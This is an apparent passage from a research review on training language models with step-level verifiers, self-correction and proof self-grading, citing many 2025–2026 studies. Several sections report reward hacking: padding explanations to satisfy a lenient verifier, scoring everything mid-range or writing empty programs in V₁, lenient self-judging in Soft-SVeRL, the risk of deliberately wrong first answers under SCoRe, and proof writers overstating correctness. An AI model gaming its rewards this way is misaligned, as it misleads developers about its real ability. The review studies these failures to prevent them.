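A verifier that approves everything has an a of 0, so its score is 0.

The benchmark has 3,400 cases with error locations marked by people. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the process reward models of the time generally performed poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They often did worse than general language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

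Poor labels were one suspected cause. *R-PRM* (2025) notes that sampled continuations introduce bias and noise into the labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, therefore combined sampled continuations with a language model's verdicts. *R-PRM* credits this combination with reducing the noise.

The Qwen team's model still had the best overall score on ProcessBench in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The paper's new method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH problems while using less step-labelled data. But a reward model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low, so good step labels still seem hard to replace for locating errors.

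General models have also improved, at least on easy problems. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* tested four open models on 400 solutions from the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. When DeepSeek-V3.2 read each solution as a whole, it located 80.7% of first errors but recognised only 79.3% of sound solutions. With the paper's method, which checks steps in both directions, it located the same share of errors and recognised 95.3% of sound solutions.

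The same method did much worse on medical reasoning with planted errors, where it located between 27% and 42% of first errors, depending on the model. Longer chains were also harder. On a puzzle that repeatedly adds neighbouring numbers in a triangle, a model with 70 billion parameters scored 98.4% on the smallest size and 56.5% on the largest.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

A step can look fine to a verifier and turn out to be wrong only because of what follows. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives an example. A small model was asked what percentage of the day a custodian spends cleaning, given 8-hour workdays and 5 days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each. The model correctly found that cleaning all the classrooms takes 1,200 minutes and that a workday has 480, but then divided 1,200 by 480 and got 250%.

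The model flagged 250% as impossible, but it kept redoing the percentage calculation and got the same result. The arithmetic was right; the mistake was comparing five days of cleaning with one day of work. After training in self-correction, the model first attributed the error to the multiplication by 100, then changed the working time to 40 hours and reached the right answer of 50%.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* proposes two tests for each step. The first checks whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and the second checks whether the next step can reasonably build on it. A step that passes the first test but fails the second marks a suspicious region. The method then splits that region into smaller steps, lists possible sources of the error, and repairs each in turn to see whether the inconsistency disappears.

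With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method located 68.1% of first errors in the GSM8K solutions, compared with 58.9% when it could not check a step against the next one. But the final choice still depends on a language model's judgement, and the method may not have found the cause even when a repair removes the symptom.

Training on checks of single steps can penalize the wrong line. If a verifier rejects "250%, which is impossible", the penalty discourages the model from writing the one line that exposes the mistake.

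### Training on recomputed steps

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang tested what happens when a program checks the steps. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems, trained on the solutions that passed a filter, and repeated this for five rounds. The strictest filter had four requirements:

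- The final answer matches the answer key.
- At least 80% of the sums that the program can read are correct.
- Named quantities do not change abruptly between distant steps.
- Counts are whole and non-negative, and parts add up to their totals where the program can tell.

The table shows accuracy on separate test problems, from GSM8K and from the harder MATH benchmark.

| Solutions kept for training | GSM8K after five rounds (80.5% before) | MATH after five rounds (45.5% before) |
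|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Those with the majority answer | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Those with the right answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Those that pass all four checks | 91.0% | 51.2% |

After the first round, checking the steps was slightly worse than checking only the answers (84.2% compared with 84.8%). The answer filter's results peaked in the third round, while the step filter's kept rising. This fits the idea that flawed reasoning steps do more damage as a model trains on them repeatedly. But the paper reports no control that randomly discarded the same number of solutions with right answers, so part of the benefit could come from training on a smaller or simpler set.

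The filter also lets some errors through. Attempt B fails because one of its two sums is wrong, but a solution with five sums can contain one mistake and still meet the 80% threshold. Solutions with no readable sums pass the arithmetic check automatically. The custodian's arithmetic would also pass, and only the answer key would reject that solution.

A model could in principle exploit the second gap by writing its sums in words, but this one did not. The share of right-answer solutions with no sums the program could read fell from about 22% in the first round to about 12% in the fifth. The share rejected for bad arithmetic also fell, from about 16% to 9%, whereas with the answer filter that share barely changed. These figures come from the same program that selected the training data, so they show only that the model learned to satisfy the program's checks. People would have to read the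 solutions to establish whether the reasoning became sound.

Zhang also trained the model to prefer solutions that passed every check over ones that were right by luck. Final accuracy hardly changed, at 91.2%. By the end, the model preferred the solution that passed in 63% of pairs, up from 46%, but it still ranked more than a third of pairs wrongly.

### Training a model to correct a step

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trains a model on pairs of steps instead of scores. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct next step over an incorrect one (Step-DPO). In the second stage, the solution already contains the incorrect step, and the model learns to prefer correcting it over continuing without a correction. For example, after "9 × 5 = 50", it should prefer "that step is wrong, 9 × 5 = 45" over "50 − 5 = 45".

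If c is the correction and s the continuation that ignores the mistake, the second stage minimises

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β · log[π(s)/π₀(s)])

where π₀ is again a frozen copy of the model, and σ is here the function 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.5, it falls to 0.41 once the correction has become twice as likely and the other continuation half as likely. The pairs are fixed in advance, so the model cannot earn anything by judging more leniently, as the self-judging model in *Soft-SVeRL* did.

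Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the two stages together raised accuracy by an average of 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K. The first stage alone raised it by 0.90 points on MATH and 0.31 on GSM8K. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each mistake increased the average gains from the two stages to 1.36 and 0.87 points. These gains are small, although some on other tests were larger.

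The trained models still missed most of their mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 33% of its incorrect steps after the two training stages. The same model flagged 50% and 55% when trained with two rival methods, but both made it less accurate on both benchmarks than before training. The paper suggests that those methods taught the model to imitate the form of a correction and to revise too often.

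### Step scores as rewards

The most direct use of a process reward model is to add its step scores to the reward. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen team, part of the family that led ProcessBench. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 37.7%, slightly below the 39.2% from ordinary answer-based training, although accuracy on MATH problems was higher.

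Ren and colleagues used the same scores to repair failed attempts. They kept the steps before the first one that scored 0.5 or less and had DeepSeek-R1 write the rest. Training on a mixture of these repaired solutions and the model's own attempts raised average accuracy to 46.6%. Replacing whole attempts with a stronger model's solutions gave 43.4%.

Much of this improvement must come from the stronger teacher model, but not all of it, since repairing failed attempts with a weaker teacher still gave 44.6%. Cutting off a solution in the wrong place also matters less here than a wrong reward would. If the process reward model cuts it off too early, DeepSeek-R1 has to write more of the solution.

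### When a step verifier is too lenient

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured exactly how far the step verifier was from the truth during training, which none of the experiments above did. The task was to explain why an access policy allows or blocks an action, chosen because a program can work out every valid reason for such a decision. Each policy looks at ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can establish which features determined any decision.

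The exact verifier compares the features a model cites with the ones that matter. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that are relevant, and recall, R, is the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cites. The score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. A more lenient verifier checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to settle the decision and ignores irrelevant ones.

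Suppose three features explain a decision. A model that cites only those three scores 1 with either verifier. A model that also cites five irrelevant features still scores 1 with the lenient verifier, but it scores 0.55 with the exact verifier because its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different verifiers and scored every result with the exact verifier. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731 on policies held out for testing.

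| What the verifier rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact reasons | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Any sufficient set of features | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Naming the needed features, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| The right decision only | 0.714 |
| Exact reasons, as extracted by a language model | 0.865 |

In the first run with the lenient verifier, the score the verifier reported ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing an average of 7.5 features by the end of that run and 8.6 by the end of the second lenient run. One late explanation cited eight features when three determined the outcome. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score from the same starting point to an average of 0.871, so the model could give better reasons, and the lenient reward led it away from them.

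Rewarding only the decision failed in a different way. The model almost always decided correctly, so nearly every attempt earned full reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Random mistakes also did harm. When the verifier misread 5% of the time whether the model had cited each feature, the true score still rose to 0.821, but at 15% it fell to 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that lenient verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones when the same amount of misranking reached the model's updates. Lenient verifiers also did more damage in a second set of runs, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

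Training with the lenient verifier also gave worse results than training with the exact one in all ten replication runs, which varied the software, the model and the training settings. But the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and three of the ten losses were within the range of chance. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference and ruled most of them out. The task checks the reasons cited for a decision rather than the steps of a derivation, and all the models had about 4 billion parameters. The results are therefore strong evidence that a lenient check on reasoning can be exploited, but weak evidence of how large the loss would be in mathematics.

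### Whether finer checks move the problem

Step checks catch some errors that answer checks accept. Suppose a verifier misses a third of incorrect steps. An answer check always accepts Attempt B, which has two incorrect steps, but this verifier would accept it only one time in nine if it missed each step independently. If whatever made it miss one step also made it miss the other, it would accept the attempt one time in three.

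A verifier that checks single steps can miss some kinds of error entirely. A program that only recomputes sums will miss the error in a solution that tests three cases and then asserts a rule for every number, because each sum is right. Grading the whole solution against a rubric might catch that leap, but only if the rubric covers it. As with whole answers, if the verifier always accepts a certain kind of bad step, that step can earn as much reward as a good one.

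Checking more steps also creates more chances to reject sound work. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a sound five-step solution passes 90% of the time and a sound twenty-step solution passes 67% of the time. Training on those verdicts favours solutions with fewer steps to check, even if longer ones explain more.

Checking single steps therefore moves the problem to the step, and how much of it remains depends on the verifier. In the policy task, an exact verifier left little room for exploitation. Recomputing arithmetic covers less, but the errors it catches are common, and the model did not learn to avoid the check in five rounds. A learned step scorer offers less assurance, since even a good one can help training more when it locates mistakes than when it sets the reward.

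Developers can check a verifier for harmful blind spots before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations with known flaws and measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two above the better. The lenient verifier did so 21% of the time, because it could not detect padding. A verifier with a 30% random error rate did so 31% of the time, yet the two did similar damage. The direction of a verifier's errors therefore matters as well as how often it makes them. The researchers recommend adding a penalty for irrelevant reasons before using a lenient check as a reward.

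## Training a model to revise, and what its revisions do

When prompted to review their answers, models often repeat them or replace correct ones with wrong ones. Developers who have an answer key can train a model to revise better, because a program can check each answer before and after revision and reward the model accordingly. After training, the model has to decide without the key whether an answer needs changing.

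### Why copying good corrections is not enough

The obvious approach is to train the model to imitate successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems. The model answered each problem, then received an instruction to correct any error and rewrite the solution. One training set contained the cases where it had corrected a wrong answer. Another paired its wrong answers with right answers from separate attempts. The researchers also extended each set with examples in which a right first answer stayed right.

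The table shows results on 500 test problems. The last row shows SCoRe, the method the researchers developed in response. The recovery and harm rates are calculated from the reported shares of problems whose answers changed.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
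| Successful revisions and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training on successful revisions alone made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones. Every example in that set starts with a wrong answer, so none shows when to leave an answer alone. Adding unchanged right answers reduced this problem but also made the model less likely to correct wrong answers. In the most extreme case, no answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong.

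Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then barely edit it. They found a second problem, distribution shift. During training, the model trained on pairs got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers that the original model had written, but worse at correcting its own. Training had changed its first answers, so the mistakes in the examples were no longer the ones it made.

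### Rewarding improvement

Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift because the model trains on answers it has just written, but the collapse still occurs. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not widen.

Suppose one model gets 60% of its first answers right and never changes an answer, while another gets 50% right and then corrects a fifth of its wrong answers. Both end at 60% and earn the same average reward, so the reward doesn't favor the model that corrects itself.

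SCoRe trains a model in two stages, the first of which prepares it for the second. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a strong divergence penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It cannot raise the reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to revise.

In the second stage, both answers earn a reward of 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus:

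bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is 10. Correcting a wrong answer therefore earns 11, keeping a right one earns 1, failing to correct a wrong one earns 0, and spoiling a right one costs 10.

A bonus like this could teach a model to get the first answer wrong so that it can correct it. A wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 in total, while two right answers would earn 2. SCoRe avoids this by applying the bonus only to the tokens of the second answer. The tokens of the first answer earn a reward only if that answer is right.

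Kumar and colleagues describe their result on MATH as a 15.6-point gain in self-correction. Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Much of the original loss probably came from the instruction to revise, which suggested that the solution might contain an error. Self-Refine, another prompting method, lowered the same model's accuracy by only 1.0 point.

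A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, which reached 61.8% on the first try. SCoRe reached 64.4% after revision, so learning to revise added about 2.6 points but required writing a second solution. The extra solution can still be a good use of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while making 16 attempts and revising each one raised it by 10.5.

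The evidence from programming is stronger. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. Training did not improve the model's first programs (52.4% were correct, compared with 53.7% before), but it raised accuracy after revision from 56.7% to 64.6%, so the whole improvement came from better revision.

Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision on MATH. Training without fresh first answers from the current model reduced the gain to 0.2 points. Further rounds of revision added little.

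### Training the check as well as the correction

In *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes an attempt, states as part of the solution whether the attempt is right, and then either stops or tries again. SCoRe does not require the model to state whether its first answer is right.

Each training example contains up to four attempts at a problem, with more attempts for problems the model finds harder. The failed attempts are the model's own, and each is followed by a verdict that it is wrong. During supervised training, the model learns to write the verdicts and the final correct solution but not the failed attempts, which serve only as context.

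Ma and colleagues compared two ways for existing models to check Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first answers. When the models solved the problem again, they recognised 91% of the right answers but only 57% of the wrong ones. When they had to test the answer without solving the problem again, they recognised 83% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers trained with the second method because it was less biased towards approving answers.

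The next stage of training used one of two versions of reinforcement learning. One rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. The other used the answer key to score every attempt and the model's verdict on each attempt, so the model could earn a reward for correctly rejecting its own mistake.

Supervised training on 3,111 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH problems from 51.0% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning raised it further, to 84.4% when it rewarded final answers and 83.4% when it rewarded each attempt and verdict. Both versions of reinforcement learning also improved the model's verdicts and corrections.

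The first jump is poor evidence that the model learned to correct itself, because training on the same number of long solutions from a stronger reasoning model reached 80.2%. This model also improved greatly with random rewards, so large gains on MATH are easy to produce with it. The same supervised method left Llama 3.1 8B's average over seven benchmarks almost unchanged (36.7% compared with 36.6%), and reinforcement learning then raised it to 40.3%. The later gains are smaller but more convincing, and they agree with SCoRe's finding that imitation alone does not teach a model to revise well.

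*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* separates the skills further. Its first stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model's first answer and its verdict on whether that answer is correct, and the second stage also rewards the revision. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B approved 93% of its correct answers to mathematics problems, but only 41% of the answers it approved were correct. Supervised training and the first stage of reinforcement learning raised the share of correct verdicts from 56% to 87%.

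The second stage uses much gentler incentives than SCoRe. With the reported settings, and leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the rewards are:

- 1 for leaving a right answer alone
- 0.9 for correcting a wrong answer
- 0.5 for revising a right answer that stays right
- 0 for leaving a wrong answer alone
- −0.3 for a revision that fails to correct a wrong answer
- −0.5 for spoiling a right answer

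Revising a wrong answer increases the expected reward only if the revision succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and a corrected answer never receives more reward than a correct first answer. Across three models, the full method beat the best ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 0.7 to 1.3 points. The large improvement in verdicts thus produced only a small improvement in answers, since a model can recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to find the right one.

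### Training a solver to compare its attempts

A model can also choose between attempts. In *V₁*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to compare them in pairs.

Comparison helps because models give high marks too freely when they score one solution at a time. On one programming problem, a model gave 12 of its 16 programs the maximum score of 10, although only 4 were correct. It then chose a program that was too slow for large inputs, but it chose a correct one when it compared the programs with each other.

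In training, the model writes several programs for each problem, and test cases determine which are correct. The model then sees two of them and scores both, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. Its reward for the comparison is

r = ½ · Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only scores with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

where v is the score and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Scoring a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1 therefore earns 0.9.

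Both conditions on this reward exist because the model exploited simpler versions. Without the 0.2 limit, it learned to score every program near the middle, which guarantees about half the reward without distinguishing between programs. When pairs could contain two incorrect programs, the model could drift towards writing empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong, so the researchers used only pairs with at least one correct program.

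The empty programs point to a risk in training a model to judge programs it also writes, since it could make the judging easier by writing worse ones. The model gained nothing by judging leniently, unlike the self-judging model in *Soft-SVeRL*, because every verdict in this training came from real tests.

With these safeguards, a model with 4 billion parameters improved on both tasks. On three programming benchmarks, its single attempts were right 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than after ordinary reinforcement learning, although only half of its training samples were programs. When it chose among 16 attempts on one of these benchmarks, it reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score programs one at a time. Training the comparisons on programs the original model had written beforehand worked less well on every benchmark, so this model, as with SCoRe, learned more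 from its current mistakes than from old ones.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Inserting mistakes into correct solutions and teaching a model to fix them would take much less compute. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using four-digit multiplication, 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles and three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

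In a fifth of the training solutions, between one and four steps were each replaced with a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and then the right step. As in S²R, the model learned to recognise and correct the wrong step, but not to write it.

The models learned to handle planted errors well. The researchers then gave them unfinished solutions ending in a natural error, which the same base model had made after training on correct solutions only. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones. In a quarter of its failures on multiplication, it repeated the mistake.

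Unrealistic planted errors do not explain the failure, because the researchers designed them to match the models' own mistakes. For multiplication, they took 100 natural errors from each model and sampled 10,000 planted errors for the same step. The samples included the exact natural error at least 95% of the time. The difficulty of checking does not explain the failure either, since a sudoku move is easy to check.

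Planted and natural errors differ in where they occur. A planted error usually lands on a step that the model would have got right. If the model would have written "9 × 5 = 45", then a planted "9 × 5 = 50" conflicts with its own answer, and it can learn to treat that conflict as a sign of a mistake. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong. If the model itself computes 50, there is no conflict, and it is likely to compute 50 again when it retries. The same wrong line can therefore be much harder to correct when the model produced it.

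Wu and colleagues do not establish the exact mechanism, but this account fits both the repeated mistakes and Tsui's earlier tests. In those tests, models could fix many planted errors but caught few natural ones, even when those were presented as the user's errors.

Training on mistakes and corrections has also helped models solve synthetic school mathematics problems. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, pretrained models on solutions that included wrong steps followed immediately by corrections. These models reasoned more accurately than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free data.

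The timing of the training may explain part of the difference, since Ye and colleagues' models saw corrections while first learning to reason, whereas Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models that already had their own habits. The two studies also emphasise different measures. Higher accuracy does not prove that a model corrects its natural errors, because examples of correction may teach it to avoid mistakes without teaching it to repair them. Even in Wu and colleagues' experiments, two of the three models gained about 10 points on sudoku, although they rarely recognised natural errors there.

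### What "wait, let me check" does

Reasoning models often write that they are going to check their work. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this checking changes anything, using eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 trajectories per model. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer. The researchers called everything after the first such line reflection, and looked at whether each new answer differed from the previous one.

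More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because a model should confirm an answer that is right. A better test is to stop the model at its first answer. When the researchers did this with Qwen3-8B, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means it gave about a quarter more wrong answers.

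Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflection. They cut solutions off after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest solutions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers, and reflection added only 0.3 points. Changing the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100% made no consistent difference.

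Reinforcement learning also raised the accuracy of first answers, by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in another, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

*ReasoningFlow*, which found that most checks come in the middle of a solution, seems to suggest the opposite. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 84% of the new steps were valid, compared with 64% of the steps they replaced. The new steps also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% versus 5%).

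The two studies measure different parts of the solution. Suppose a model writes "9 × 5 = 50. Wait, that should be 45. 45 − 5 = 40. Let me check: yes, 40." *ReasoningFlow* counts the correction of 50 as a successful check. Kang and colleagues treat it as part of the work leading to the first answer, 40, and count only the last sentence as reflection. They would therefore record a correct first answer followed by a check that changed nothing.

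So models can correct mistakes while they work and still rarely change an answer once they reach it. Reinforcement learning improves first answers, but this may be because models make fewer mistakes or because they correct more of them before answering. Kang and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Nearly two-thirds of the steps that models replaced while working through a solution were already valid, although a step can follow correctly from its premises and still carry forward an earlier mistake. The models' expressions of doubt were informative but unreliable. Steps they commented on favourably were correct 78% of the time, compared with 46% for steps they rejected or doubted. A language model judged the steps' validity, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

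Many wrong steps also need no repair. In the reasoning models, about 80% of errors never fed into a final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of work. Another 6% fed into an answer that was still correct, and only 14% led to a wrong one. Penalising every wrong step in training would therefore also penalise many harmless attempts to explore a problem.

### Recovery from inserted errors

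Researchers can test whether a model recovers from an error by inserting one into its solution, so that they know there is something to correct. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a number, an operation or a key phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text without being told to look for mistakes.

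| Model | GSM8K accuracy without an inserted error | With an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The two models trained specifically for reasoning, QwQ and R1, recovered best. Llama and Qwen, which lacked such training, still solved over 40% of the problems, sometimes writing "Wait a minute" before correcting the error. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen an ability that larger models already have. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since R1 is also by far the largest model in the table.

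QwQ recovered much less often when another model had written the altered opening, with its accuracy falling from 66.4% to 24.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's checking may be tied to its own style of writing. R1 was much less sensitive to who wrote the opening, scoring 87.0%.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered almost perfectly from most changes to their reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems. When the researchers inserted reasoning about an unrelated problem, the models continued it for a few steps, then identified it as irrelevant and returned to the original question.

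The models also wrote "Wait" when the researchers inserted a correct step from a different model. They then accepted the step and continued. "Wait" can therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar text, even when it is correct. If unfamiliarity also helps models notice inserted errors, these tests overstate how well models catch their own errors, which look familiar to them.

Silver and colleagues raise a similar concern and propose a more realistic test. Researchers could choose a wrong continuation to which the tested model assigns a high probability, instead of having another model insert the mistake. This requires the tested model's token probabilities, which the services they used did not provide.

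## Checks anchored outside the model

The methods that taught models to revise well all needed an answer key or a set of tests. A mathematical proof has no final number to check, so the verifier has to judge the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write proofs in ordinary language, grade them, and revise them until it found nothing left to fix. The rewards came from a grader derived from the same model, which is close to the arrangement that critics of self-verification warn about. The model still reached gold-medal scores in two olympiads, probably in large part because the grader had learned from human experts.

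### Grading proofs, and grading the criticisms

The researchers collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, many of them from mathematical olympiads. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound argument with small errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. A proof grader then learned by reinforcement learning to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. Its reward was

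1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the grader's score and s is the experts'. Giving full marks to a proof that the experts scored at 0.5 therefore earned 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so a grader that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 gets full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts mark the grader's written criticisms too, and used those marks to train a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the proof grader's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so that a correct score no longer got full reward if it was based on an invented flaw.

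On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both rewarded and measured this improvement, so the experts' marks would have been stronger evidence.

### Paying for an honest self-assessment

The next stage trained a model to write proofs, with the proof grader's score as the reward. When the researchers asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

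R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here, s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of zero. The table shows the reward in six cases, all with m = 1.

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
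| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fatal flaw in a proof earns a reward of 0.24, and hiding it earns nothing. A good proof always earns more than a bad one with an honest assessment, so the writer can't gain by producing proofs that are easy to reject. *V₁* needed a separate safeguard against that risk.

The incentive for honesty is fairly coarse, though, because the formula favours claiming the most likely verdict over expressing doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of getting a 1 from the grader and a 40% chance of getting a 0. Claiming a score of 1 then adds 0.144 to the expected reward, claiming 0.5 adds 0.12, and claiming 0 adds 0.096.

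More importantly, s is the grader's assessment, which can be wrong. If the grader misses a flaw, the writer earns full reward for missing it too. But the writer cannot make the grader more lenient, because the researchers trained the grader first and then trained a separate copy, starting from the same weights, to write proofs. In *Soft-SVeRL*, a single set of weights wrote and judged, so lenient judging increased the reward and training collapsed.

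### When automatic labels replace the experts

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. At first, experts labelled these with the help of several AI analyses of each proof. The researchers later automated the work:

1. The grader analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier votes several times on every analysis that reports a flaw, and a majority has to confirm it.
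3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that survives the vote, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

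Repeated checking helps most with flaws that the grader sometimes detects. If each analysis independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of eight analyses will find it 94% of the time. If the grader never detects that kind of flaw, all eight will miss it. The proof then receives a 1, and that label trains the next grader to accept similar proofs. Expert labels in the early rounds make such blind spots less likely but do not rule them out, so auditing some of the accepted proofs still makes sense.

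### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the researchers used the finished model alone to write and check proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported a flaw, and wrote a revision for each pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds, so a single problem could produce more than 8,000 revisions.

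Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and made only minor errors on the other. It scored 118 out of 120 points, compared with a best human score of 90 that year.

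People judged these proofs, so the results are good evidence that self-verification can produce sound arguments as well as right answers. The model also seemed able to detect its own failures. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its work. However, only four problems across the three contests were not fully solved, so the results barely test this ability.

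Other results in the paper depend on the model's own grader. On 91 problems at the level of a national high-school contest, the model's single attempts beat those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject, but they were judged by the final version of the grader used to train the model. The same grader measured the improvement from repeated revision on 31 olympiad problems. This gives the model an advantage, because it was trained to score well with that grader. The paper also doesn't compare the model with one trained on the proof score alone, so it is unclear how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

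### Self-checking when training stalls

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan that uses self-checking more sparingly. Training mostly rewards outcomes, and a verification phase starts only when the model stops improving or settles into a poor strategy. During this phase, the model also judges the attempts it has just written. The developers report that this speeds up training and leads to better solutions, but they give no figures.

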